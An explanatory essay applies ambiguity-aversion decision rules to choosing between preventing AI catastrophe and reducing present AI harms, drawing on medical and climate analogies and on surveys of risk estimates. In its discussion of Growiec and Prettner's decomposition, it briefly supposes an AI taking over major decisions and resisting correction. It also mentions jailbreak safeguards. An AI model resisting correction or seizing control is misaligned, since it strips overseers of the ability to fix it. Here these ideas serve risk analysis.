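# Uncertain AI hazards and uncertain remedies: what ambiguity aversion recommends

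## Unknown probabilities and the worst-case rule

Ambiguity aversion is a preference, other things equal, for options with known probabilities over options with unknown ones. Economists and philosophers have studied it since the 1960s, mostly using bets on coloured balls, but it also bears on a dispute about artificial intelligence (AI). Some people would put money and political effort first into preventing a catastrophe, such as AI systems permanently escaping human control or killing everyone. Others would start with harms that AI already does, such as when hiring software marks down qualified applicants because of their race or sex. An ambiguity-averse person has to deal with two uncertainties about the catastrophe. It has never happened, so no one can estimate its probability from past frequencies, and it is also hard to say how much any proposed remedy would lower that probability.

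Alignment research is technical work meant to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend for them. A pause is a voluntary or compulsory halt in developing more capable systems. A bias audit checks whether an automated system treats groups of people unequally, for example by comparing how often it recommends men and women for interview.

Decision theorists speak of risk when the chooser knows the probability of each outcome, as with a fair die, and of ambiguity when the chooser does not. The economist Frank Knight, who drew the distinction in 1921, used "uncertainty" for what most people in the field now call ambiguity. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026), a paper on decisions that people make with AI assistance, uses "ambiguity" for probabilities that are unknown but in principle knowable, and "uncertainty" for settings where even the list of possible outcomes is missing.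 AI catastrophe may belong partly in that last class. For the rules below, it is enough to define ambiguity broadly as not knowing the probability of an outcome, whether or not further research could supply it.

### Ellsberg's urns

The standard demonstration uses two imaginary urns, which the economist Daniel Ellsberg described in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961). One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls. The other holds 100 red and black balls in a mix unknown to the bettor, so it could contain anywhere from 0 to 100 red balls. A winning bet pays $100 and a losing one pays nothing.

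Within either urn, most people do not care which colour they bet on. When they have to choose an urn for a bet on red, most choose the 50–50 urn, and when the bet is on black they choose the 50–50 urn again. This looks harmless, but it fits no probability at all. Let r be the bettor's probability of drawing red from the unknown urn. Preferring the 50–50 urn for red means that r is less than 1/2. Preferring it for black means that 1 − r is less than 1/2, so r is more than 1/2. No number does both. (The minority who choose the unknown urn both times have the same trouble in reverse.)

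This mattered because the statistician L. J. Savage had shown that anyone whose choices obey a short list of postulates acts as though they had a probability for every event and maximised expected utility. Expected utility is the average of the utilities of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. One of the postulates, the "sure-thing principle", requires that a choice between two options not depend on what happens in cases where both pay the same. The urn choices break either this principle or the requirement that preferences form a complete and consistent ranking.

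Ellsberg's evidence was informal. He questioned colleagues under what he called "absolutely nonexperimental conditions", though a nearly identical experiment by John Chipman had a similar result. He was impressed that many of them kept to their choices after he showed them the conflict with the postulates. Paul Samuelson and Gerard Debreu followed the postulates, while Savage violated them when Ellsberg last tested him. Whether the persistent violators are reasonable is still disputed, but they plainly had not just made a mistake.

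Ellsberg's explanation was that people respond to the quality of their information as well as to the odds it suggests. He expected ambiguity wherever information is scanty, unreliable or conflicting, or where people's expectations differ widely, as with the results of research and development. Forecasts of AI catastrophe meet all of these conditions. A little evidence does not remove people's aversion to ambiguity. When bettors first drew two or four balls from the unknown urn, and got equal numbers of each colour, they became somewhat less reluctant to bet on it but still preferred the urn with known odds.

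### Four rules for choosing without a probability

*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which applies this theory to AI systems far more capable than people, contrasts two broad approaches. Bayesian decision-makers pick a subjective probability distribution even when the probabilities are unknown, average over it and take the option with the highest average. Others look for an action that works uniformly well, so they do without a single distribution and consider how each option fares across all the possibilities.

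The urns can illustrate the alternatives. If the $100 prize has a utility of 100 and no prize has a utility of 0, a bet on the 50–50 urn has an expected utility of 50. For the unknown urn, we can use an assumption from *On the desire to make a difference* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2022) that the bettor cannot rule out any probability of black between 40 and 60 per cent. A bet on black from that urn then has an expected utility somewhere from 40 to 60, and so does a bet on red.

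Maxmin is the most cautious of the rules. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, a working paper that became a journal article in 1989, value an option f by its lowest expected utility over the set C of probability distributions that the chooser regards as possible:

V(f) = min E_π[u(f)], where π ranges over C.

Here u is utility and E_π is the average under the probabilities in π. A bet on either colour has a worst-case value of min(40, 60) = 40 for the unknown urn and 50 for the known one, a pattern that no single probability could produce.

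The formula follows from axioms about preference, two of which matter most. Under the first, mixing each of two options with the same sure thing must not reverse a person's preference between them. Under the second, if a person is indifferent between two options, a mixture of the two must be at least as good as either. The unknown urn shows why someone might want the mixture. A bettor who tosses a coin to decide which colour to back has an even chance of winning whatever the urn contains, so the lowest value rises from 40 to 50. Gilboa and Schmeidler prove that anyone who satisfies their axioms chooses as though applying maxmin to some set of distributions, but the theorem does not specify which set a person should have.

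The "worst case" in maxmin is the worst probability, and it is easy to confuse this with the worst outcome. An older rule ranks options by their worst possible payoff and ignores probabilities altogether. Ellsberg pointed out that this older rule cannot explain his findings, using an urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Every bet on that urn has a worst payoff of zero and a best payoff of $100, so the older rule ranks them all equal. Expected utilities do differ:

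| Bet | Value if none of the 60 is black | Value if all 60 are black | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| Black | 0 | 66.7 | 0 |
| Red or yellow | 100 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| Black or yellow | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 |

Most people prefer red to black, and "black or yellow" to "red or yellow", as maxmin recommends. Maxmin differs from a rule that considers only the worst outcome, and the difference is important for catastrophes. If human extinction is possible whatever anyone does, the worst-outcome rule gives no reason to make it less likely. Maxmin does, because a lower probability of extinction raises the expected value.

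Many people would find it excessive to ignore the favourable end of the range. Alpha-maxmin gives it some weight:

V(f) = α × (lowest expected utility) + (1 − α) × (highest expected utility), with α between 0 and 1.

At α = 0.75 the unknown urn is worth 0.75 × 40 + 0.25 × 60 = 45, still less than 50. With this symmetrical range, the bettor prefers the known urn when α is above one half and the unknown urn when it is below. *Decision Making under Uncertainty* (2020) uses the same convention, in which α = 1 gives maxmin and α = 0 gives its optimistic opposite, maxmax. Some other authors attach α to the best case, so their α corresponds to 1 − α here. Ghirardato, Maccheroni and Marinacci (2004) supplied axioms for the rule in *Differentiating ambiguity and ambiguity attitude*, as part of an attempt to separate how much ambiguity a person perceives from how the person responds to it.

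The same separation motivates the smooth model. Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, let the chooser attach weights to the candidate distributions, so that some count as more plausible than others:

V(f) = E_μ[ φ( E_π[u(f)] ) ].

The chooser calculates the option's expected utility under each distribution π, transforms each result with an increasing function φ, and averages the transformed results using the weights μ. If φ is a straight line, this is ordinary expected utility. If φ is concave, meaning that it flattens as it rises, bad results lower the average more than equally large good results raise it, and the chooser is ambiguity-averse. Suppose the bettor gives equal weight to 40 and 60 per cent black, and φ is the square root. The unknown urn scores (√40 + √60)/2 ≈ 7.04 and the known urn √50 ≈ 7.07. The bettor slightly prefers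 the known urn, because the unknown one is as good as a sure utility of about 49.5, compared with 50 for the known one.

Increasing the curvature of φ lowers the value of the unknown urn. With φ(x) = −(1/k) exp(−kx), which Klibanoff and colleagues derive as the case of constant ambiguity aversion, the urn is worth about 45.7 at k = 0.1 and about 40.7 at k = 1. Its value approaches 40, the maxmin value, as k grows without limit, so Klibanoff and colleagues treat maxmin as the extreme of infinite ambiguity aversion. They also object that when a maxmin chooser uses a wide set of distributions, an observer cannot tell whether the person has little information or is merely very cautious, because the same set reflects both. That objection seems fair, and it applies to anyone who argues from the top of a range of catastrophe probabilities.

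Minimax regret starts from a comparison between options. For each distribution, one asks how far an option falls short of the best one available, and then takes the option whose largest shortfall is smallest:

The minimax regret rule chooses the option f with the smallest worst-case regret, R(f). For each probability distribution π in the set C of those considered possible, the regret of f is the expected utility of the best option on the menu minus the expected utility of f. R(f) is the largest such regret, so R(f) = max_{π∈C} { max_g E_π[u(g)] − E_π[u(f)] }, where g ranges over the menu.

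Gilboa and Schmeidler credit minimax regret to Savage and distinguish it from their own rule, maxmin. For a bet on black, the known urn can fall short of the unknown urn by up to 60 − 50 = 10, and the unknown urn can fall short of the known urn by up to 50 − 40 = 10. Minimax regret therefore gives a tie, while maxmin favours the known urn. The two rules can also recommend opposite choices. If the probability of black from the unknown urn could be anything from 40 to 90 per cent, maxmin still picks the known urn (50 against 40), but minimax regret picks the unknown urn, because it can fall short by only 10 while the known urn can fall short by 40.

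When options are judged by what else was available, an option that the bettor does not take can, oddly, break a tie between two others. With the range of 40 to 60, the known urn and the bet on black from the unknown urn tied. Now suppose the menu also includes a bet on red from the unknown urn. If that urn is 40 per cent black, the bet on red is worth 60, so the bet on black now falls short by 20. The known urn's largest shortfall is still 10, so it wins outright. *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (2012), which extends the rule to distributions of unequal plausibility, accordingly describes a family of preference rankings, one for each menu.

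### The worst-case argument for preventing catastrophe

Suppose a funder can either try to prevent an AI catastrophe or reduce a present harm that researchers have measured well. The hazard is the probability of catastrophe without the preventive work, and the funder knows only that it lies somewhere in a wide range.

Maxmin values each option at the probability that makes it look worst. Some chance of catastrophe remains whichever option the funder picks, so both look worst when the hazard is at the top of its range. An intervention that removes a fixed proportion of the hazard also prevents the most expected loss there. The value of reducing the well-measured harm barely increases, because its range is narrow and the top is close to the middle. A funder who was indifferent between the two options at the middle of the hazard range will therefore prefer to prevent the catastrophe after adopting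 maxmin.

Under the worst-case argument, a probability counts for more because nobody can estimate it, contrary to the common reaction that such a probability should not count for much.

I think this argument depends quite heavily on maxmin in particular, because a wide range of probabilities does not support the conclusion unless the decision rule is also pessimistic.

 

Under alpha-maxmin, the funder in effect uses the hazard a fraction α of the way up the range, so an α of one half gives the midpoint and no increase. The smooth model with a concave φ gives extra weight to the higher hazards without relying only on the highest. Like an α of one half, minimax regret gives no increase when these are the only two options. Neglecting prevention causes the most regret if the hazard is at the top of its range, while neglecting the present harm does so if the hazard is at the bottom. Balancing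 these two regrets is equivalent to using the midpoint. A maxmin funder, by contrast, relies entirely on the highest probability that cannot be ruled out, which probably has the least evidence behind it.

The argument also assumes that prevention works to a known degree, so that only the size of the hazard is uncertain. Greaves and colleagues doubt this for efforts against extinction risks of human origin, among which they count advanced AI. Trials and feedback can guide a well-chosen health programme, whereas the effectiveness of work on extinction risk often seems "to a far greater extent a matter of guesswork". A maxmin funder must assume the worst about the remedy as well as the hazard. If alignment research or a pause might achieve next to nothing, the funder must value it as though it will, and so multiply the high hazard by a very small effect. Whether that reverses the ranking depends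 on the numbers for both options, and the other option's effect is uncertain too, since measuring a bias accurately does not show how much of it an audit will remove.

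## Not knowing the hazard and not knowing the effect

Let p be the hazard, which is the probability of catastrophe without the preventive measure, and let e be the measure's effect, which is the proportion of the hazard it removes. The measure lowers the probability of catastrophe by pe, to p(1 − e). If p is 10 per cent and e is 0.3, the remaining risk is 7 per cent. The measure removes the hazard entirely if e is 1 and has no effect if e is 0. If e is negative, the measure increases the risk, so an e of −0.3 would raise it from 10 to 13 per cent.

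Hazard ambiguity means not knowing p, and effect ambiguity means not knowing e. We don't need p for a harm that is already happening, such as biased hiring, but its remedies still have an effect, which is the proportion a of the harm they remove.

Some people who doubt a remedy are unsure only about the size of its effect. They may be confident that alignment research helps, without knowing whether it will remove 2 per cent of the hazard or 60. Others are unsure whether the remedy would reduce the hazard or increase it. This doubt is more serious, because doing nothing is the safer choice over the part of the range where the remedy increases the hazard.

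Side effects are changes in something other than the probability of catastrophe. For example, a pause might delay new medicines. The expression p(1 − e) leaves out side effects, so anyone comparing options has to count them separately. If a remedy also makes catastrophe more likely in some way, as when safety research speeds up AI development, that effect is already part of e.

The effect also depends on whether anyone carries out the measure as designed. Suppose a treaty would remove 60 per cent of the hazard if governments enforced it and nothing if they did not. If the chance of enforcement is q, then e is 0.6q. Technical experts might agree on the 0.6 and still not know e, because q depends on politics.

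### Sufficient or necessary

Two simplified cases separate ambiguity about the hazard from ambiguity about the effect of trying to prevent it. In both, a person can work on preventing catastrophe or support a nearer project, such as a health programme, that is sure to do 1 unit of good. A future without catastrophe is worth 100 units. In the first case, prevention is certain to work but may not be needed. In the second, catastrophe is certain without prevention, but prevention may fail.

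| Case | Choice | Value if prevention would make the difference | Value if it would not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient, perhaps unnecessary (e = 1, p unknown) | Prevention | 100 | 100 |
| Sufficient, perhaps unnecessary (e = 1, p unknown) | Nearer project | 1 | 101 |
| Necessary, perhaps insufficient (p = 1, e unknown) | Prevention | 100 | 0 |
| Necessary, perhaps insufficient (p = 1, e unknown) | Nearer project | 1 | 1 |

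Someone who follows maxmin and cannot rule out any value of the unknown number chooses prevention in the first case, because a certain 100 is better than a worst case of 1. In the second case they choose the nearer project, because a certain 1 is better than a worst case of 0.

The two choices require very different amounts of pessimism, however. Under alpha-maxmin, the nearer project in the first case is worth α × 1 + (1 − α) × 101, or 101 − 100α. Prevention wins whenever α is above 0.01, so even a strong optimist would choose it. In the second case, prevention is worth 100(1 − α), and with stakes this unequal the nearer project wins only if α is above 0.99, which is maxmin or very close to it. A moderately ambiguity-averse person with an α of 0.75 would value prevention at 25 in the second case and choose it in both.

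Ambiguity aversion matters more when the ranges are narrower, and even a mild degree of it then produces opposite choices in the two cases. If p in the first case lies between 0 and 2 per cent, the nearer project is worth between 99 and 101, and anyone with an α above one half chooses prevention. If e in the second case lies between 0 and 0.02, prevention is worth between 0 and 2, and anyone with an α above one half chooses the nearer project.

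Neither case is realistic, because nobody has a measure that is certain to remove the hazard, and few people think catastrophe is certain without one. In general there are three possibilities: the measure is unnecessary (probability 1 − p), it prevents a catastrophe (pe), or it fails to prevent one (p(1 − e)). A measure that might backfire adds a fourth, in which it causes a catastrophe that would not otherwise have happened.

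Prevention then has an expected value of 100(1 − p + pe), which is higher than the nearer project's 1 + 100(1 − p) if pe is more than 0.01. Someone who knows both probabilities needs only this product to choose between the projects. A hazard of 0.5 and an effect of 0.02 give as much reason to act as a hazard of 0.02 and an effect of 0.5. For an ambiguity-averse person, it also matters which of the two numbers is unknown.

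### Estimates of the hazard

Published estimates of p cover almost the whole range from 0 to 1. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, collect figures from a list kept by the campaign group PauseAI. They range from less than 0.01 per cent, given by the computer scientist Yann LeCun, to more than 95 per cent, given by the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two pioneers of neural networks, gave about 20 and 50 per cent respectively. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-range predictions, gave 0.38 per cent.

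Larger groups give less extreme numbers. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the wording of the question. In March 2026 the mean forecast on the prediction site Metaculus was a 5 per cent chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100, with about 3 percentage points of that from AI. Growiec and Prettner note that this figure is probably too optimistic, since forecasters who wrongly predict survival lose nothing if nobody is left to care about their scores.

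Some of the spread comes from people answering different questions. Extinction is a narrower event than permanent loss of control, and the time horizons vary. But people also disagree when the question is the same. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that in a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median domain expert gave a 6 per cent chance of human extinction by 2100 from all causes, and the median superforecaster gave 1 per cent. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate on the 38 shorter-range questions checked so far, so their record gives no reason to prefer either group's p.

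Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue in *Dark Speculation* that nobody can list everything that could go wrong with the most advanced AI, which they see as a more basic problem than disagreement over a number. They propose that teams invent detailed catastrophe scenarios and that insurance underwriters then estimate the likelihood and cost of each. An incomplete list also makes e harder to estimate, because a safeguard designed for the catastrophes people have imagined may do nothing about the rest.

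Evidence can still narrow the range for particular hazards. Forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?* saw the results of a randomised trial that tested whether access to language models improves people's laboratory skills. Most then slightly lowered their estimates of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, and the estimates moved closer together. They had also seen one another's forecasts, which may explain some of the convergence.

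### Hazards that contain effects

Someone who gives a probability of AI catastrophe will usually have allowed for the safety research and regulation they expect, so their figure is the risk that remains after those efforts. Jones needs p to be the risk in a world that spends nothing on mitigation, but as he describes the survey, it simply asked researchers to quantify the risk.

Suppose two forecasters both say 5 per cent. One expects ordinary precautions to remove a fifth of the hazard, so her p without them is 0.05/0.8, or 6.25 per cent. The other expects them to remove three quarters, so his is 0.05/0.25, or 20 per cent. Their estimates of the hazard differ by a factor of more than three only because they disagree about e. Their 5 per cent is the right p for judging an additional measure that neither of them expected, but it is too low for judging the precautions as a whole. People can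 therefore keep hazard and effect separate only if they say which measure they are talking about.

A harder case is a fact that changes both numbers at once, such as how difficult alignment is. Growiec and Prettner break the probability of catastrophe into four steps:

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

Here p₁ is the probability that AI able to outperform people at every economically valuable task arrives in the period considered, and p₂ is the probability that it then takes over the main decisions. The probability that its goals conflict with human welfare from the start is p₃. If they do not, p₄ is the probability that it resists correction when its goals later turn out to be wrong.

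Suppose that alignment research halves p₃ and changes nothing else. The table shows the result for three of the scenarios that Growiec and Prettner constructed to match well-known estimates.

| Scenario | p₁, p₂, p₃, p₄ | Hazard | Risk after halving p₃ | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic about alignment | 1, 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 15.2% | 11.6% | 0.24 |
| Agnostic | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 18.8% | 15.6% | 0.17 |
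| Pessimistic | 0.9, 0.95, 0.9, 0.9 | 84.6% | 80.8% | 0.05 |

The same research success has a much smaller proportional effect where the hazard is highest, because an AI that starts out aligned will probably go wrong later anyway. The risk falls by 3 or 4 percentage points in each scenario, so pairing the highest p with the highest e would greatly overrate the research. This pattern depends on the intervention, since a pause that halved p₁ would have an e of 0.5 in every row.

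The four probabilities are only illustrations, but their pattern fits a division among AI experts that Growiec and Prettner mention. Experts who regard AI as a controllable tool give a low p, and those who regard it as an uncontrollable agent give a high one. Someone who moved from the first group to the second would raise their p and, presumably, lower their e for alignment research. They would still have to estimate p and e separately, even though a single discovery about alignment could resolve much of the uncertainty about both.

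### Estimates of the effect

Surveys of e are harder to find, and their questions are often only roughly about e. In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) asked 76 experts about 27 measures that AI developers could take. The experts rated how strongly they agreed that each measure would effectively reduce four kinds of risk: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, threats to public health and safety such as biological weapons, and harmful bias.

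Depending on the risk, 70 to 91 per cent agreed about reporting safety incidents and sharing security information, and 62 to 87 per cent about independent audits before release. The listed measure closest to a pause was a set of limits, set by an outside body, that would require a company to halt development or deployment if it breached them. Between 51 and 78 per cent thought this would work.

These percentages give the share of experts who agree, not the value of e. Even if 87 per cent agree that audits reduce a risk, the audits might remove a twentieth of it or half. The experts who disagree may think audits are useless or harmful.

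Uuk and colleagues also told the experts to assume that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out well and that a competent regulator oversaw it. This removes doubt about implementation, and Uuk and colleagues accept that it may have led to overestimates. They also did not fully consider costs. Only 7.9 per cent of the respondents worked in industry, compared with 17.2 per cent of the people invited, so the survey may underrepresent people who know how hard the measures are to implement. The four risks did not include AI systems escaping human control.

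For one narrower danger, the same people have supplied both p and e. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. The participants estimated the probability that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* gives the median expert's answers:

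| Assumption | Probability in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with two safeguards in place | 0.4% |

One safeguard protects AI models against users who try to trick them into ignoring their restrictions. The other legally requires companies that sell synthetic DNA or RNA to screen customers and orders. A fall from 1.25 to 0.4 per cent implies an e of 0.68. If the hazard is only the increase that AI causes, from 0.3 to 1.25 per cent, the safeguards remove 0.85 of the 0.95 percentage points, and e is about 0.89. Both figures are rough, because a ratio of two medians may not match any single expert's view.

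These experts, too, assumed that the safeguards they were judging were in place. Most had also underestimated AI, predicting that it would not match a top team of virologists at troubleshooting experiments until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025. That is a reason to put a wide range around 0.68, though it does not show that the experts were wrong about the safeguards.

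### Two economic models of prevention

Growiec and Prettner calculate what share of consumption a benevolent planner would give up every year, forever, to replace a risky future with "cornucopia", in which AI reliably serves human welfare and the danger is gone. They assume growth of 30 per cent a year, a discount rate of 3 per cent and utility that rises with the logarithm of consumption. With these assumptions, the planner would give up 87.5 per cent of consumption to remove a 10 per cent chance of immediate extinction.

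This price is for a remedy with an e of 1, as in the first of the simplified cases. The same utility function also gives prices for partial remedies, assuming that people pay every year for as long as humanity survives. The planner would then give up about 66 per cent of consumption for an e of 0.5, about 20 per cent for an e of 0.1 and about 2 per cent for an e of 0.01. Growiec and Prettner conclude that underinvestment in safety and alignment research is "colossal". That could well be true even if research removes only a hundredth of the hazard. But their model does not relate spending on research to the amount of risk removed, and if e is zero the planner should pay nothing.

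Jones does make this connection. In the notation used here, his assumption about spending is

e = φ[1 − (1 − ξ)^(sT)],

where s is the share of GDP spent on mitigation each year and T is the number of years before the danger arrives. φ is the proportion of the hazard that unlimited spending could remove. ξ is the proportion of this removable part that a whole year's GDP would remove.

In his baseline, p is 1 per cent, φ and ξ are both 0.5 and T is 10. The best choice is to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP a year, even with no value placed on future generations. This removes two thirds of the removable half, for an e of about 0.33. Changing one assumption at a time gives the following results:

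| Assumption | Best spending (% of GDP a year) | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8 | 0.67% |
| Hazard of 0.5% | 8.3 | 0.39% |
| φ = 0.2 | 5.9 | 0.93% |
| φ = 0.8 | 20.8 | 0.39% |
| ξ = 0.2 | 7.2 | 0.93% |
| ξ = 0.8 | 12.5 | 0.57% |

The best level of spending depends as much on the remedy as on the danger. In Jones's equation, the hazard p and the removable share φ appear only as a product, so halving either one reduces spending by the same amount. Spending falls if ξ, the effectiveness of spending, is low because money buys little safety, but it also falls if ξ is high because less money is needed. If φ or ξ is a fifth of its baseline value, the best amount to spend is zero.

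Jones has no data on φ or ξ, so he runs 10 million simulations, drawing φ evenly from 0 to 1, ξ from 0 to 0.99 and the hazard from 0 to 2 per cent. He also varies the value of life and the time available. The best level of spending averages 8.1 per cent of GDP, but it is zero in 33.1 per cent of the simulations. Gilson (2026), in an article for Stanford's business school, explains that in these cases the risk is negligible or efforts to reduce it would be ineffective.

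The average of 8.1 per cent comes from simulations that each find the best spending for a planner who knows the values drawn. A real planner has to choose one level of spending without knowing them, and the best level may not be 8.1 per cent. Jones's ranges also go no lower than zero, so mitigation in his model can be useless but never increase the risk. A planner who applied maxmin to these ranges would still spend nothing, because e could be zero.

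## Why the two kinds of ambiguity push in opposite directions

Doctors often face hazard ambiguity and effect ambiguity one at a time. A doctor may have a reliable treatment but not know how likely it is that the patient is ill, or may know the patient is ill but not how often the treatment works. Berger, Bleichrodt and Eeckhoudt (2013) show in *Treatment decisions under ambiguity* that ambiguity aversion makes a doctor more willing to treat when the diagnosis is ambiguous, and less willing when the effects of the treatment are.

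The doctor is pessimistic in both situations. Pessimism about the diagnosis is a reason to treat, because the doctor fears that the patient is ill, while pessimism about the treatment is a reason not to use it, because the doctor fears that it will fail.

### Two patients under maxmin

Suppose an untreated person has a utility of 100 if healthy and 40 if sick. The treatment has side effects, so it lowers a healthy person's utility to 95, but it raises a sick person's to 65. If p is the probability of disease, expected utility is 100 − 60p without treatment and 95 − 30p with it. The doctor has read two equally good studies of patients with these symptoms. In one, 5 per cent of the patients had the disease, and in the other, 25 per cent did.

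| Diagnosis unknown | p = 0.05 | p = 0.25 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 97 | 85 | 91 | 85 |
| Treatment | 93.5 | 87.5 | 90.5 | 87.5 |

Treatment is better whenever p is above one sixth. The two studies average 15 per cent, just below that threshold, so a doctor who averages them does not treat, while one who follows maxmin acts on the higher estimate, 25 per cent, and treats.

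Now suppose a patient certainly has a disease, and that their utility without treatment is 50. With treatment, their utility is 90 if it succeeds and 10 if it fails, so the expected utility of treatment with a failure rate of q is 90 − 80q. Again there are two studies, and the failure rate was 20 per cent in one and 60 per cent in the other.

| Treatment outcome unknown | q = 0.2 | q = 0.6 | Average | Worst case |
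|---|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Treatment | 74 | 42 | 58 | 42 |

The doctor who averages treats this patient, since 58 is more than 50. The maxmin doctor does not, because treatment could be worth as little as 42.

Both results depend on the spread of expected utilities, meaning how far an option's expected utility varies across the probabilities that the doctor cannot rule out. When the diagnosis is unknown, treatment narrows the spread from 12 points to 6, because it helps most if the patient is ill. When the outcome of treatment is unknown, treatment widens the spread from 0 to 32 points. An ambiguity-averse person values an option less when its spread is wider, so ambiguity aversion favors treatment in the first case and counts against it in the second.

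Berger and colleagues proved their result with the smooth model, where a curved function φ applies that penalty. With the exponential φ and k = 0.1, treating the patient with the uncertain diagnosis is as good as a sure utility of 90.1, compared with 89.3 for doing nothing. For the patient with the certain disease, the figures are 48.5 for treating and 50 for doing nothing. Maxmin gives the same choices by larger margins.

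Milder aversion may change one decision and not the other. Under alpha-maxmin, a doctor treats the possibly healthy patient if α is above about 0.58, and treats the sick patient if α is below 0.75. A doctor with an α of 0.7 therefore treats both, whereas a doctor who averages treats only the sick one. The theorem concerns the direction in which aversion moves a decision, and it may take a good deal of aversion to change the decision.

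Wider disagreement between the studies has a similar effect to stronger aversion. If the two estimates of p were 0 and 30 per cent, with the same average, treatment's worst-case advantage would grow from 2.5 points to 4. If the failure rates were 10 and 70 per cent, its worst-case disadvantage would grow from 8 points to 16.

The same arithmetic applies to a measure against catastrophe. Let L be the loss from a catastrophe and c the cost of the measure. Doing nothing is worth −pL, and adopting the measure is worth −p(1 − e)L − c. If e is fixed and p could be anywhere in a range of width Δp, the value of doing nothing varies by LΔp and the value of acting by only (1 − e)LΔp. If p is fixed and e could be anywhere in a range of width Δe, the value of doing nothing is constant and the value of acting varies by pLΔe.

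Ambiguity about the hazard adds little to the case for a weak measure, since a measure with an e of 0.05 narrows the spread by only 5 per cent. Ambiguity about the effect counts against a measure more when the hazard is high, because p multiplies that ambiguity.

### Adding a test

Doctors who are unsure can often order a test before deciding. Sevim and Felder (2022), in *Decision Thresholds for Medical Tests Under Ambiguity Aversion*, added this option to both problems. Their model has two possible probabilities, one high and one low, and the doctor gives some weight to the high one. As that weight rises, the doctor starts to prefer testing at one threshold and stops preferring it at a second, higher one.

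When the diagnosis is ambiguous, the doctor does nothing at low weights, tests at middling weights and treats without a test at high ones. Sevim and Felder prove that ambiguity aversion lowers both thresholds. Testing has a smaller spread than doing nothing, and treating without a test has a smaller one still, so at each threshold an ambiguity-averse doctor prefers the more active option.

When the treatment is ambiguous, the order reverses. The doctor treats without testing if the high failure rate seems unlikely, tests first if it seems fairly likely, and does not treat if it seems more likely still. One such test is a lung-function test before surgery, which helps predict who will have complications. Ambiguity aversion again lowers both thresholds, but here that means less treatment.

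Because both thresholds move the same way, the range of weights at which the doctor tests can become wider or narrower. Suppose the doctor with the uncertain diagnosis can use a free but poor test, which gives the right answer for 60 per cent of sick patients and 60 per cent of healthy ones. Treating only those who test positive is worth 98 − 43p. The thresholds are then as follows, in terms of the weight the doctor gives to the 25 per cent estimate:

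| Ambiguity aversion | Starts testing at | Treats without testing from |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.8% | 90.4% |
| Moderate (k = 0.1) | 15.4% | 82.0% |
| Strong (k = 1) | 0.0% | 0.8% |

Moderate aversion widens the testing range from about 57 percentage points to about 67, but strong aversion nearly eliminates it because the doctor then treats almost everyone. Under the theory, then, whether ambiguity-averse people want more tests depends on what they would do without one. Aversion makes a test more attractive to people who would otherwise do nothing about a possible disease, and less attractive to those who would otherwise treat it.

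Earlier work disagreed on this point. The economist Arthur Snow found that information that reduces ambiguity is always valuable to someone averse to it, whereas Michael Hoy and colleagues used ambiguity aversion to explain why few people take genetic tests. Sevim and Felder attribute part of the difference to the fact that people may dislike not knowing the true probability, as in Ellsberg's urns, or may dislike waiting to hear which result the test will give. The second dislike reduces testing regardless of whether the ambiguity is about the diagnosis or the treatment. Sevim and Felder think this matters less when an effective treatment exists, since people then have more reason to find out.

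Sevim and Felder also discuss who is entitled to be ambiguity-averse. A doctor may reasonably follow the preferences of an ambiguity-averse patient if nobody else bears the consequences. But they cite the welfare economist Marc Fleurbaey's argument that regulators should not let their own anxiety about uncertainty affect decisions made for the public. The reply is that a person who has chosen a probability somewhat arbitrarily is right to be cautious about relying on it. The same dispute applies to a pause on AI development, because governments would also be deciding for other people if they imposed one.

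### Climate policy

Climate economists face several unknown quantities at once, and the effects of ambiguity about them follow much the same pattern. *Multiple climate ambiguities and optimal carbon emission abatement decisions* (Liu, Wang and Zhang, 2025) uses the smooth model to calculate how far a planner should cut carbon emissions. An ambiguity-neutral planner cuts them by 51.49 per cent compared with business as usual. The cuts cost 0.80 per cent of output, and the remaining climate damage costs another 1.46 per cent.

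Liu and colleagues then made the planner averse to ambiguity about one quantity at a time, with the aversion parameter set at 10:

| What the planner is averse to not knowing | Optimal cut in emissions | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (neutral) | 51.49% | – |
| How much emissions warm the climate | 56.93% | +5.44 |
| How much warming damages the economy | 54.11% | +2.62 |
| How much it costs to cut emissions | 48.79% | −2.70 |

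Ambiguity about climate sensitivity or the damage from warming, both part of the hazard, leads to deeper emissions cuts, while ambiguity about the cost of cutting leads to shallower ones. When Liu and colleagues combined these sources in pairs, ambiguity about climate sensitivity and ambiguity about damage reinforced each other, while ambiguity about damage and ambiguity about cost had opposing effects. Separately, ambiguity about damage and ambiguity about cost change the cuts by almost the same amount.

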